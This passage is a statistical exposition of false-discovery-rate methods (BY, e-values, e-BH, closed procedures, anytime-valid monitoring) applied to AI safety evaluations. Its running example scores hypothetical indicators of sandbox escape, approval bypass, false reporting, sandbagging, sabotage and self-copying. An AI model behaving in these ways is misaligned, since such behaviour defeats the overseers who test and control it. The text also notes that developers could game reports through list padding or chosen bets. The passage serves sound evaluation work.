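Many statisticians consider BY too cautious. Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves wrote that the adjustment is very often unneeded. They described the joint distribution that attains the bound under the global null as "quite bizarre", and Shang and Guo note that the known distributions that attain it are far from normal. According to Fithian and Lei, people often use BH where it has not been proven to control the false discovery rate, partly because they believe typical dependence makes BH conservative.

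The results for normal statistics support this view. At α = 0.05, the worst known one-sided case has an FDR of 8.1%, whereas BY corrects for a possible FDR of 37% on a list of 1,000 indicators. But faults in an AI evaluation may not produce normal statistics.

An evaluator willing to estimate how often faults occur can get a more useful bound. Suppose a shared fault affects a fraction f of evaluations, and in the rest the p-values are valid and either independent or PRDS. The FDP is at most 1 when there is a fault, so BH's FDR is at most π₀α + f. If α is 5% and faults affect 1% of evaluations, the FDR is at most 6%, however many indicators there are and whatever the fault does. Unlike BY's guarantee, this bound also covers faults that make the p-values invalid.

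The estimate of f is hard to justify. A developer that has used the same judge and scaffold for years may have had few opportunities to discover a shared fault. If an outside evaluator has no basis for estimating f and the list is short, Holm's rule is the better choice. BY is most useful when the list is long, many of the dangers are likely to be real, and the people relying on the results need a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's account of how the indicators are correlated.

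## E-values and the e-BH procedure

BY needs the divisor Hₘ for its guarantee to hold under arbitrary dependence. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2021) introduced e-BH, a counterpart of BH that gives the same guarantee as BY without a divisor. To use it, the evaluator has to measure the evidence for each danger with an e-value instead of a p-value. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence of danger.

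### An e-value as the payout of a bet

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain e-values in terms of betting. A sceptic of the null hypothesis pays one dollar before the test and receives E dollars afterward, where E is the e-value calculated from the results. If the null hypothesis is true, the sceptic can't expect to make a profit, so turning one dollar into 50 is good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

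In the sandbox test, the threshold rate is 5%. Suppose the evaluator bets that the true rate is 10%. Each escape attempt multiplies the evaluator's money by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each trial without an attempt multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, and for a safer system it is below 1. After n independent trials with x attempts, the e-value is

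$$E=\left(\frac{0.10}{0.05}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{n-x}$$

This is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results at a 10% rate divided by their probability at a 5% rate. For 18 attempts in 200 trials, it is 14.0.

A single e-value can also serve as a test. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. At α = 0.05, the evaluator can therefore flag any indicator with an e-value of 20 or more. The sandbox result's e-value is below 20, although its p-value of 0.012 is well below 0.05.

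The evaluator could match the power of the p-value test with a bet that pays 20 dollars for 16 or more attempts and nothing otherwise. But if that bet loses, the evaluator has no money left for later rounds. Ramdas and Wang prefer the likelihood ratio because it maximizes the expected logarithm of the payout if the true rate is the one the evaluator bet on. Evidence then grows fastest over repeated rounds.

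### Averaging and multiplying

Unlike p-values, several e-values for the same null hypothesis can be averaged to give another valid e-value, whatever the dependence between them, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. For example, if three judge models score the same transcripts and produce e-values of 14, 30 and 4, each valid by itself, then their average of 16 is also a valid e-value.

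Multiplying e-values can produce much stronger evidence, but it is valid only if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. A fresh batch of trials meets this condition, even if the evaluator ran it only because the first batch looked suspicious. If another 200 sandbox trials also produced 18 attempts, the combined e-value would be 14.0 × 14.0, or about 195. Multiplying the three judges' e-values would be invalid because it would count the same transcripts three times. E-processes extend this method of combining evidence to monitoring that can stop at any time.

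The likelihood ratio assumes that trials within a batch are independent. Wang and Ramdas point out that the average of non-negative outcomes, divided by the highest average the null hypothesis allows, is an e-value under any dependence between trials. For the sandbox test, this gives 9%/5% = 1.8. Allowing for any dependence greatly limits the strength of the evidence, since this e-value could not exceed 20 even if the system tried to escape in every trial.

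E-values can also help an evaluator decide which expensive tests to run. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a cheap estimate F, which need not be a valid e-value, to set the probability of running the full test. With the method's tuning parameter set to 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.5/F, or zero if F is below 0.5. An automated score of 10 for pathogen advice would therefore lead to an expert review 95% of the time. The evaluator records half of the review's e-value if the review takes place, and F if it doesn't. When the null hypothesis is true, skipped reviews contribute at most 0.5 to the expected value of the recorded number and completed reviews at most another 0.5, so the recorded number is a valid e-value however poor the estimate is.

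### The e-BH procedure and its proof

E-BH sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k at which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk). It then flags the k indicators with the largest e-values. For ten indicators and α = 0.05, the thresholds are 200, 100, 66.7 and so on down to 20.

The proof takes two steps. Let eᵢ be the e-value of a harmless indicator, with R flags in all and V of them false. If e-BH flags this indicator, it adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value must also be at least m/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αeᵢ/m. If e-BH does not flag it, it adds 0, which is also at most αeᵢ/m because e-values are never negative. Adding up all the harmless indicators gives

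$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{harmless}}e_i$$

The second step takes the expected value of both sides. Each of the m₀ harmless indicators has an expected e-value of at most 1, so

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{harmless}}\mathbb{E}[e_i]\le\frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha=\pi_0\alpha$$

The proof requires no assumption about how the e-values depend on each other. The first inequality is arithmetic and holds in every evaluation, not just on average. R depends on all the e-values, but the bound no longer contains R when we take expectations. The second step uses only the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

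The argument uses only the fact that every flagged e-value is at least m/(αR). As with BY, the guarantee therefore also covers a shorter list if every e-value on it meets the threshold for a list of that length. A biosecurity team could report only two of ten indicators if both had e-values of at least 100.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes e-BH as the standard way to control the FDR with e-values and covers its use in choosing AI models' settings after training.

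### Why ordinary p-values need a correction

If e is an e-value, then 1/e is a valid p-value by Markov's inequality, and BH applied to these p-values flags exactly what e-BH flags. BH therefore controls the false discovery rate for these p-values under arbitrary dependence. This guarantee does not extend to p-values in general, because the reciprocal of an ordinary p-value is not an e-value. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected value of 1/p is infinite.

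Betting explains how 1/p differs from an e-value. For any number r fixed in advance, a contract that costs one dollar and pays 1/r dollars when p ≤ r is fair. The number 1/p is the payout of the best such contract, chosen after the result is known. Ramdas and Wang therefore warn against comparing 1/p with an e-value on the same scale.

BH uses only which interval between its thresholds contains p, not the exact value of 1/p. Its decisions therefore stay the same if we replace 1/p with m/(αj) when p is in the j-th interval, and with 0 when p is above α. The expected value of this replacement can be as high as Hₘ, by the same interval calculation that produced BY's harmonic sum.

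BH is therefore e-BH applied to numbers that can be Hₘ times too large on average, and the proof above again gives the bound π₀αHₘ. BY uses the same payouts but makes each interval narrower by a factor of Hₘ. This lowers the expected payout to 1, so the payouts are e-values.

Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) explain in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* that every procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH in a looser sense. After running the procedure, the evaluator gives each flagged indicator the value m/(αR) and every other indicator 0. The expected values for harmless indicators may individually exceed 1, but they add up to at most m, which is enough to prove FDR control. If an analysis involves random choices, the evaluator can repeat it, average these values and apply e-BH. This makes the result more stable but usually reduces power.

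### The ten indicators

Most indicators in the running example have only a p-value. To obtain e-values, we convert each p-value to the normal test statistic z that would produce it in a one-sided test. The likelihood ratio for an effect of δ standard errors against no effect is then

$$E=e^{\delta z-\delta^2/2}$$

The expected value of this ratio is 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and lower when p tends to be higher. The ratio is therefore a valid e-value for any valid p-value, even if the original data were not normal. The evaluator must choose δ before seeing the results. An effect size of 2.5 corresponds to a true rate of about 9% in the sandbox test and gives the following e-values.

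| Rank | Indicator | p-value | e-value | e-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, exploit writing | 0.0004 | 192 | 200 |
| 2 | B, approval bypass | 0.0021 | 56 | 100 |
| 3 | C, false reporting | 0.0061 | 23 | 66.7 |
| 4 | D, sandbox escape | 0.012 | 12.4 | 50 |
| 5 | E, pathogen advice | 0.023 | 6.4 | 40 |
| 6 | F, sabotage | 0.041 | 3.4 | 33.3 |
| 7 | G, self-copying | 0.12 | 0.83 | 28.6 |
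| 8 | H, manipulation | 0.31 | 0.15 | 25 |
| 9 | I, sandbagging | 0.55 | 0.03 | 22.2 |
| 10 | J, fraud help | 0.83 | 0.004 | 20 |

E-BH flags no indicators, although A comes close. The average of the ten e-values is 29.5, and this average is itself an e-value under the global null. Because it exceeds 20, the evaluator can conclude under arbitrary dependence that at least one danger is real, but e-BH does not identify which. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (2026) notes that a closed version of e-BH based on averages never flags fewer indicators than e-BH and can flag more.

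Whether e-BH flags A depends on the chosen effect size, δ. At δ = 3, A's e-value is 259 and e-BH flags it, as it would for any δ from about 2.55 to 4.15. At δ = 1, A's e-value is only 17, which is too low to flag. B's e-value cannot exceed about 60 for any effect size, so e-BH would not flag B.

An evaluator who does not want to guess an effect size can use a general-purpose calibrator, a decreasing function of the p-value that averages 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One common choice, 0.5/√p, gives A an e-value of only 25.

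### Recovering lost power

E-BH leaves much of the evidence in the e-values unused. In the example, an e-value of 192 has the same effect as one of 100, because there is no threshold between 100 and 200. An e-value below 20 has no effect. The bound in the proof still counts each e-value in full, so the actual FDR is often far below α.

Wang and Ramdas recover some of this waste by boosting, which multiplies each e-value by a factor b of at least 1. To choose b, the evaluator needs to know the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis. The evaluator can raise b until the boosted e-value, rounded down to the nearest e-BH threshold or to 0, has an expected value of 1 under the null. For the ten indicators at δ = 2.5, the largest allowed b is about 2.47. Boosting raises A's e-value to 474 and B's to 139, so e-BH flags both, as BY does. C's e-value rises only to 57, below its threshold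 of 66.7.

This boost is valid under arbitrary dependence. If the e-values are PRDS, the factor only has to satisfy t × Pr(bE ≥ t) ≤ 1 at each threshold t, which allows a factor of about 6.68. Indicator E's e-value then rises to 43, above its threshold of 40, and e-BH flags A to E, the same five indicators as BH. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (2026) develops a related method for evaluators who only partially know the null distribution. The method multiplies every e-BH threshold by the same constant below 1 and remains valid under arbitrary dependence.

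An evaluator who knows how the indicators depend on each other can use that knowledge to flag more of them. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) adapts Fithian and Lei's conditional calibration to e-values. For each indicator, a program calculates how much of the allowed error e-BH would use under the known dependence, then loosens the indicator's threshold until all of it is used. An indicator that meets its new threshold receives a boosted e-value just large enough for e-BH to flag it along with the indicators flagged originally, and any other indicator receives 0. Lee and Ren prove that e-BH never flags fewer indicators with these new values than with the original ones.

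Calibrated e-BH was tested on 100 positively correlated normal statistics, ten of which had real effects. Its gain over plain e-BH was largest when the e-values assumed the wrong effect size. With ten flags, the e-BH threshold is 200. An e-value built for an effect size of δ = 3 reaches that threshold when the statistic is about 3.3 standard errors, but one built for δ = 1 reaches it only at 5.8. Plain e-BH with δ = 1 therefore detected very little even when the effects were strong, while calibrated e-BH came much closer to BH. However, the improvement depends on knowing the correlations, and an evaluator who knows them has less need for a procedure that is valid under unknown dependence.

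Bose and Bartroff (2026), in *Optimal Certified Multiple Testing with E-values*, use randomness instead of extra knowledge. Their rule gives each indicator the score

$$G_i=\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min(e_i,e_j)$$

The rule then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and flags every indicator whose score is at least that high. They prove that no other rule in a broad class, which includes e-BH, gives any indicator a higher chance of being flagged. The indicator with the largest e-value always has a score of α times the average e-value. In the running example, that indicator is A and its score is 0.05 × 29.5 = 1.47. Because this is above 1, the rule is certain to flag A, which e-BH narrowly fails to flag. It flags B with probability 80%, C with 46% and D with 30%.

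In one of their simulations, with 100 independent tests and 30 real effects, this rule detected 29% of the effects and e-BH detected 15%. But random flags are as hard to defend here as in Fithian and Lei's method. The proof covers the whole random list, so it does not justify keeping A and discarding the flags that depended on the draw. If a team uses the rule, someone outside the team should make the draw, and only once.

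### E-values that are slightly wrong

Real e-values may not be exactly valid. If the expected value for a harmless indicator can be as high as 1 + ε, the last line of the e-BH proof gives

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\pi_0\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$$

If the expected e-values are 10% too high, the bound therefore rises by 10%, from 5% to 5.5% when every indicator is harmless. If only some indicators are affected, the bound rises by less. Wang and Ramdas know of no comparably simple result for BH.

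However, a small bias in the data can make ε large. Suppose a system's true rate of escape attempts is exactly 5%, and a faulty judge raises the measured rate by 0.1 percentage points. The expected multiplier per trial rises from 1 to 1.00105, which compounds over 200 trials to an expected e-value of 1.23. With a bias of half a percentage point, the expected e-value is 2.9. If all ten indicators were harmless, the FDR bound would be about 14% if they all had the larger bias and 5.9% if only one did.

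Systems well below the threshold have some protection. With a true rate of 4% and the same half-point bias, the expected e-value is only 0.35. Longer tests make the problem worse for systems at the threshold, because the bias compounds over more trials. Evaluators should therefore check the judge against human labels before relying on a large e-value from a long run.

### Power compared with BH and BY

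Wang and Ramdas compared the methods on normally distributed test statistics, with real effects of three standard errors. They calculated the e-values using the correct effect size. The table shows the average number of flags at α = 0.05 for independent tests, with boosting that is valid under arbitrary dependence.

| Tests | Real effects | BH | BY | e-BH | Boosted e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
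| 1,000 | 200 | 149 | 79 | 71 | 85 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 8,564 | 4,818 | 5,234 | 5,809 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 178 | 109 | 160 |

Boosted e-BH raises more flags than BY when real effects are common and fewer when they are rare. Both raise far fewer flags than BH. With 1,000 tests, an average of only 0.7% of the flags from boosted e-BH were false, well below the permitted 5%. The results for 1,000 tests hardly changed under two kinds of negative correlation. With the larger boost for PRDS e-values, e-BH raised 148 flags, almost as many as BH.

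The pattern is similar when we add e-BH to the earlier comparison for the sandbox test, where the system's true rate is 10%. The e-value comes from the bet on a 10% rate, without boosting.

| Other indicators certain to fire | e-BH | BY | Holm's rule | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 14% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 of 9 | 53% | 63% | 63% | 79% |
| 50 of 99 | 53% | 53% | 35% | 79% |

Even with the right bet, plain e-BH is never the most powerful of the four, so Holm's rule remains the better choice for a short list with ordinary p-values under arbitrary dependence. Wang and Ramdas likewise recommend e-BH mainly for evidence that already comes as e-values. E-values can arise when results accumulate over several rounds, or when the data do not support the assumptions behind a p-value.

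In an example from finance, they looked for cryptocurrencies with positive expected growth among 496 coins. Each e-value was the final wealth from investing one dollar, and each p-value was the reciprocal of the highest wealth reached along the way. When the strategy kept half of its wealth in the coin and rebalanced every month, e-BH selected 42 coins at α = 0.05 and BY selected 15. When it bought and held the coin, e-BH selected 3 and BY selected 11.

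The choice of bet can therefore matter more than the choice of procedure. A developer who wanted a clean report could bet on an implausible effect size and get weak e-values for every danger. The evaluation plan should fix the list of indicators and the bet for each one, based on the smallest excess over the threshold that would change the release decision.

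## Testing every subset of indicators to flag more of them

E-BH and BY both give up power to remain valid under arbitrary dependence. Xu and colleagues recover some of that power, without randomness or extra assumptions, using what they call the e-Closure principle. As in the classical closed procedure, the evaluator examines every subset of the indicators, but gives each subset an e-value instead of a yes-or-no test.

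### The condition on a list of flags

The evaluator first fixes a rule that gives each subset S an e-value, e_S. Its expected value must be at most 1 whenever every indicator in S is harmless. The evaluator may then report a list of flags R if, for every subset S,

$$e_S\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|R\cap S|}{|R|}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the list that lies in S. If S contained exactly the harmless indicators, this share would be the false discovery proportion. A list therefore needs strong evidence against every subset that would make many of its flags false.

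The proof takes two lines. Let N be the set of indicators that really are harmless. The evaluator does not know N, but N is one of the subsets, so the condition holds for it:

$$\mathrm{FDP}=\frac{|R\cap N|}{|R|}\le\alpha\,e_N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{FDR}\le\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[e_N]\le\alpha$$

Conversely, every method that controls the FDR has this form. If such a method returns the list R, each subset S can be given the value (1/α) × (the share of R that lies in S). For the set of harmless indicators, this value has expectation FDR/α, which is at most 1, so it is a valid e-value. The list R then meets every condition exactly. These e-values only reproduce the original method. Improving on it requires larger e-values that are still valid.

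### Where e-BH loses power

E-BH is equivalent to the version of e-Closure that adds up the e-values in each subset and divides by m, the number of indicators on the whole list. This version is valid even for compound e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected values for the harmless indicators add up to at most m. The values m/(αR) that turn any FDR method into a form of e-BH are compound e-values.

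Ordinary e-values meet a stricter requirement, that each one has an expected value of at most 1. This lets the evaluator divide the sum of a subset's e-values by the size of the subset instead of by m. If only three of ten indicators are harmless, e-BH divides the sum of their e-values by ten, which gives an expected value of at most 0.3. Dividing by three gives their average, whose expected value can be as high as 1. Closed e-BH uses these averages, is valid under arbitrary dependence, and never flags fewer indicators than e-BH.

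### Closed e-BH on the ten indicators

In the running example, e-BH flags nothing. Exploit writing (A) has an e-value of 192, and dividing by ten gives 19.2, just short of the required 20.

Closed e-BH flags A. For a list that contains only A, every subset containing A must average at least 20, and the other subsets have no minimum. The lowest average among the subsets containing A is 26.5, for the subset of all the indicators except approval bypass (B).

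The evaluator cannot add B to the list. Suppose that B and the six indicators from pathogen advice (E) to fraud help (J) were the harmless ones. Half of the list would then be false discoveries, so the average e-value of these seven indicators would have to be at least 10. It is 9.6. B's e-value is 56 and would have to be a little over 59, whereas e-BH would require 100.

Boosting helps here too. If we take the boosted e-values that are valid under arbitrary dependence and round each one down to an e-BH threshold, e-BH flags A and B, and closed e-BH also flags false reporting (C).

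Closed e-BH can even flag an indicator whose e-value is below 20. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with e-values of 60, 39 and 11. At α = 0.05, e-BH flags the first two and closed e-BH flags all three. When closed e-BH flags three indicators, each e-value only has to reach 20/3, provided the averages over larger subsets are high enough.

A drawback of closed e-BH is that whether it flags one indicator can depend on the e-value of another that it does not flag. If two indicators have e-values of 36 and 0, closed e-BH flags neither, because their average is 18, below the required 20. If the second e-value were 4, the average would be 20 and closed e-BH would flag the first indicator alone. Similarly, if pathogen advice had a p-value of 0.016 instead of 0.023, closed e-BH would flag approval bypass but still not pathogen advice.

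This is mathematically sound. B goes unflagged because B and E to J might all be harmless, and stronger evidence against E makes that less plausible. But it is awkward in a safety report, because a later correction to the pathogen results could remove the flag for approval bypass. Adding unremarkable indicators has the opposite effect. Three more with e-values near zero would bring one of A's averages below 20 and remove A's flag. The evaluator should therefore publish all the e-values, including those of unflagged indicators.

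### Closed BY

BY divides the range of p-values into intervals of width α/(mHₘ) and gives an indicator in the j-th interval the e-value m/(αj). Closed BY does the same for each subset separately, using the subset's size s instead of m. The intervals are wider for smaller subsets. Averaging the resulting e-values and multiplying by α turns the condition into

$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{j_i}\;\ge\;\frac{|R\cap S|}{|R|}$$

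where jᵢ is the number of the interval that contains indicator i's p-value. Indicators with p-values above α/Hₛ add nothing.

For the ten indicators, BY flags only A and B, while closed BY also flags C. The subset that comes closest to failing the requirement is C together with E to J. It has seven members, so its intervals are 0.05/(7 × 2.59), or 0.00275, wide. C's p-value of 0.0061 is in the third interval and contributes 1/3, and the other six p-values contribute nothing. One of the three flagged indicators is in this subset, so the required total is 1/3, which the subset meets exactly.

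Sandbox escape (D) is not flagged. With four flags, the subset D to J would need 1/4, but D's p-value is in the fifth interval and contributes only 1/5.

Closed BY now flags A, B and C, as Holm's rule does, but Holm's rule still has the stronger guarantee. On longer lists with many real dangers, where BY already had the advantage over Holm's rule, closed BY should replace BY because it never flags fewer indicators than BY and requires no new assumption.

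Xu and colleagues also improve the procedure based on Su's limit, which requires positive dependence only among the harmless indicators. On the running example, both the original and the closed version flag only A.

### Closed BH

Improving BH itself was harder, and Xu and colleagues at first left the problem open. Goeman solved it in June 2026 with closed BH, which never flags fewer indicators than BH. In the running example, closed BH flags the five indicators that BH flags (A to E) plus sabotage (F).

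F's p-value of 0.041 misses BH's rank-6 threshold of 0.030, which allows for the possibility that all ten indicators are harmless. If only F to J were harmless, only five indicators could produce false flags, and the threshold for six flags would be 6 × 0.05/5 = 0.06, which F meets. F misses the stricter thresholds for subsets of eight or more, but those subsets must include some of A to E, whose low p-values provide enough evidence without F.

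Closed BH therefore uses the gap between α and π₀α, the level at which BH controls the FDR. The gain is small when few indicators fire. With 100 indicators and fewer than ten flags, closed BH barely improves on BH.

Closed BH is valid under PRDS, as BH is. It is also valid under a weaker condition, similar to the one that Blanchard and Roquain used for BH:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{m_0}\sum_{i\ \text{harmless}}\frac{\mathbf 1\{p_i\le T\}}{T}\right]\le 1$$

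Here T is the threshold that closed BH uses for subsets of size m₀. The condition restricts a single average over the harmless indicators, whereas PRDS restricts how each harmless p-value relates to the whole list. If the expected value is γ instead of 1, the FDR is at most γα. In Goeman's simulations of 200 positively correlated normal statistics, γ never exceeded 1.1, even for two-sided tests, which can violate PRDS. At α = 5%, a γ of 1.1 would allow an FDR of at most 5.5%, and the simulated FDR stayed below 5%. The simulations did not include negative correlations or the occasional shared faults that could affect an AI evaluation, so they offer limited reassurance to an evaluator with a single judge.

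Closed BH is also more vulnerable to padding than BH, because it can flag a p-value above α. A developer who padded the list with tests that are certain to fire could get an indicator with such a p-value flagged. In one of Goeman's examples, with seven p-values, BH at α = 0.05 would flag two indicators and closed BH would flag six, including one with a p-value of 0.094. Closed BY, like BH, cannot flag a p-value above α.

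### Gains on real data

Xu et al. and Goeman tried their procedures on the same six data sets. The table shows the number of flags at α = 0.05.

| Data set | Tests | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack trial | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| School assessments | 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Example in the R software | 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Example in the fdrtool package | 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
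| Breast cancer genes | 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| Leukaemia genes | 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

On the three largest data sets, closed BY raises 5% to 12% more flags than BY, and closed BH raises 2% to 5% more than BH. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference between BY and BH, so closure does not recover most of the flags lost by allowing for arbitrary dependence.

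Closed e-BH gains more. On the cryptocurrency data that Wang and Ramdas used, it selected 62 coins instead of 42 when the strategy kept half its wealth in the coin, and 9 instead of 3 when the strategy bought and held the coin. BY selected 11 in the buy-and-hold case, still more than closed e-BH.

### Choosing a list after seeing the results

Several lists can meet the condition at once, and the false discovery proportion of each is at most αe_N. The largest of these proportions therefore averages at most α, so the evaluator can look at all the results and then report any list that meets the condition, for any reason.

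For the ten indicators, closed BY gives three valid lists: A alone, A and B, or A, B and C. A team that works on false reporting cannot report C alone. If C and E to J were all harmless, the only indicator on that list would be a false alarm, and those seven indicators together provide only a third of the evidence needed to report C alone.

Sometimes two or more lists tie for the longest. With e-values of 40, 10 and 10, closed e-BH lets the evaluator flag the first indicator with either of the others, but not all three. The evaluator could then pick whichever of the two points to the more serious danger or is easier to investigate. The report should still mention the other list, or readers may assume that the omitted indicator had weaker evidence.

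Unlike closed BY and closed e-BH, closed BH offers almost no choice of which list to report. All its valid lists have the same length and differ only by swapping indicators with similar p-values. In the running example, the only valid list is A to F. An evaluator who finds the flag for sabotage unconvincing cannot drop it or go back to BH's list of five, so they have to choose between BH and closed BH before seeing the results.

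Xu and colleagues cite a result by Finner and Roters that if an evaluator may report any part of a list and still control the FDR, the full list must control the FWER. This is a stricter standard than FDR control, and Holm's rule meets it.

### Choosing the error rate or the level

The evaluator can also switch to controlling the FWER after seeing the results, by reporting every indicator that would be valid as a list of one. If any of these indicators is harmless, its list has a false discovery proportion of 1. The worst proportion among the valid lists averages at most α, so the probability of reporting any harmless indicator this way is at most α. In the running example, the evaluator can report A with FWER control using either closed e-BH or closed BY. An evaluator could therefore publish a short list of firm flags inside a longer list of tentative ones.

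An evaluator might also report the closed e-BH list when it has at least five flags and the shorter FWER list otherwise. The guarantee then covers the two kinds of error together, averaged over all evaluations, so it does not ensure that 95% of the short lists are free of false flags.

With closed e-BH, the evaluator can even choose the level α after seeing the data, because the e-values do not depend on it. Approval bypass narrowly missed the list at 5%, but A and B together are valid at 5.3%, and the evaluator may report them at that level. In closed BY, the e-values do depend on α, so the evaluator has to fix the level used to calculate them in advance, even if they choose the level for the final report later.

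The guarantee is harder to interpret when the level depends on the data, because it then means that the ratio of the false discovery proportion to the reported level averages at most 1. This does not imply that 5.3% of the flags in reports with a level of 5.3% are false. On a harmless system, every flag is false whatever the reported level, and the guarantee only ensures that at most 5.3% of evaluations produce flags with a reported level of 5.3% or less. A fixed level may be easier to use when deciding on a release.

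### Using prior knowledge

*Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* proves that no other procedure that accepts arbitrary e-values can uniformly improve on closed e-BH. The same is true of versions that use weighted averages instead of plain ones. Every other FDR procedure for arbitrary e-values can be improved on by one of these weighted versions, so the evaluator only has to decide how to set the weights.

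Suppose an earlier model often bypassed approval. Before testing the new one, the evaluator could decide to count B's e-value twice in every subset except the full set of ten. The average for B and E to J would then be 15.4 instead of 9.6, and closed e-BH would flag both A and B. With these weights, the evaluator can also always report at least what e-BH would flag, because every indicator has a weight of at least 1/10 in every subset that contains it. The evaluator must set the weights before seeing the e-values, since weights chosen afterwards could favour whichever indicator came closest to a flag.

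Logical links between hypotheses can also help by ruling out some subsets. Comparing a new model and three predecessors with each other on one metric takes six tests. These have 63 non-empty subsets, but only 14 could be the exact set of true null hypotheses. For instance, if the new model equals two of its predecessors, those two must equal each other. The evaluator can ignore the other 49.

Suppose the e-values for the new model against its three predecessors are 80, 20 and 20, and the three comparisons among the predecessors have e-values of 0. At α = 0.05, closed e-BH flags only the first difference if it checks every subset, but can flag all three differences from the new model if it checks only the possible subsets.

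### The cost of checking every subset

Ten indicators have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which a computer can check immediately. The 60 metrics in Anthropic's audit would have more than a billion billion subsets, but most of these checks are redundant. For a given number of indicators from inside the list being tested and a given number from outside it, only the subset with the weakest evidence needs checking. Checking A alone takes 10 subsets, and checking A and B takes 18.

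With this shortcut, the work needed to find the longest list grows roughly as m² log m for closed e-BH and m³ for closed BY. For 60 metrics, m³ is only 216,000. Closed BH also has a fast algorithm. The developers of these closed procedures have released them in a free R package called eClosure, so an outside reviewer who has the p-values or e-values can rerun the analysis. Checking the flags by hand is much harder than with Holm's rule or BH.

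## Indicators watched over time or proposed during a search

The procedures described so far assume that the evaluator fixes the list of indicators, collects all the data and analyses it once. Many evaluations do not meet these assumptions. An evaluator may check the results every day and run more trials if they seem worrying. A developer may keep monitoring a system for months after its release, and an automated auditor may generate new indicators while it searches. E-values suit these cases better than ordinary p-values, but only under conditions that a single analysis does not need.

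### Why repeated looks break a p-value

A p-value's guarantee covers one analysis, at a sample size that does not depend on the results. If an evaluator recalculates the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls to 0.05, each look adds another chance of a false positive. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of 200 fair coin tosses and tested each series for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. The test had a nominal error rate of 5%, but it rejected at least once in 16.5% of the series. Five tests on separate data would have produced at least one false positive about 23% of the time, so the overlap between looks reduces the error rate only a little.

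If the evaluator can keep collecting data and retesting forever, the error rate rises to 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes in discussing online product experiments. This happens because the test statistic keeps fluctuating however much data comes in. A z-statistic from the first 100 observations has a correlation of only 0.1 with one from the first 10,000, so tests spaced this far apart give the evaluator nearly independent chances of a false flag.

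### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that gives a valid e-value whenever the evaluator stops. More exactly, it is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … such that, if the null hypothesis is true,

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le 1\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau$$

A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the information available at that moment. "Stop when the e-value first reaches 20" qualifies, but "stop just before the e-value starts to fall" does not, because it requires knowing future e-values.

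The earlier sandbox bet, which starts with one dollar, is an e-process. If the system's true rate is 5% or less, no trial has an expected profit, whatever happened in earlier trials, so no rule for when to stop betting can produce an expected profit. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) develop this idea into a general theory in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, where the evaluator may stop or continue for any reason.

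The evaluator can also flag a single indicator the first time its e-process reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the null hypothesis,

$$\Pr\left(E_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

To see why, suppose α = 0.05 and the evaluator stops when the money reaches 20 dollars or after n trials, whichever comes first. The expected amount at that point is at most one dollar. It is also at least 20 times the probability of having reached 20 dollars, so that probability is at most 1/20. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for unlimited monitoring. In the coin-tossing simulation, a test of this kind rejected in 3.1% of the series. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same contrast in simulated survey experiments with a check after every ten respondents. The anytime-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%, while ordinary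 p-values produced far too many false positives.

This flexibility does not necessarily require extra trials. If the system's true rate is 10%, the logarithm of the evaluator's money grows by about 0.021 per trial, and reaching 20 dollars takes between 145 and 179 trials on average. The fixed test uses 200 trials and still misses 14% of such systems. But some runs of the sequential test take much longer than 200 trials, so with a deadline it would also miss some dangerous systems. Ramdas and Wang call it a myth that sequential methods must be less effective because they have to account for repeated looks.

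### A second round for the ten indicators

In the running example, e-BH flagged nothing after the first round, although exploit writing (A) came close. Suppose the evaluator finds this inconclusive and runs fresh trials on all ten indicators. Multiplying each indicator's e-values from the two rounds gives these results, sorted by product.

| Rank | Indicator | First round | Second round | Product | e-BH threshold |
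|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, exploit writing | 192 | 4 | 768 | 200 |
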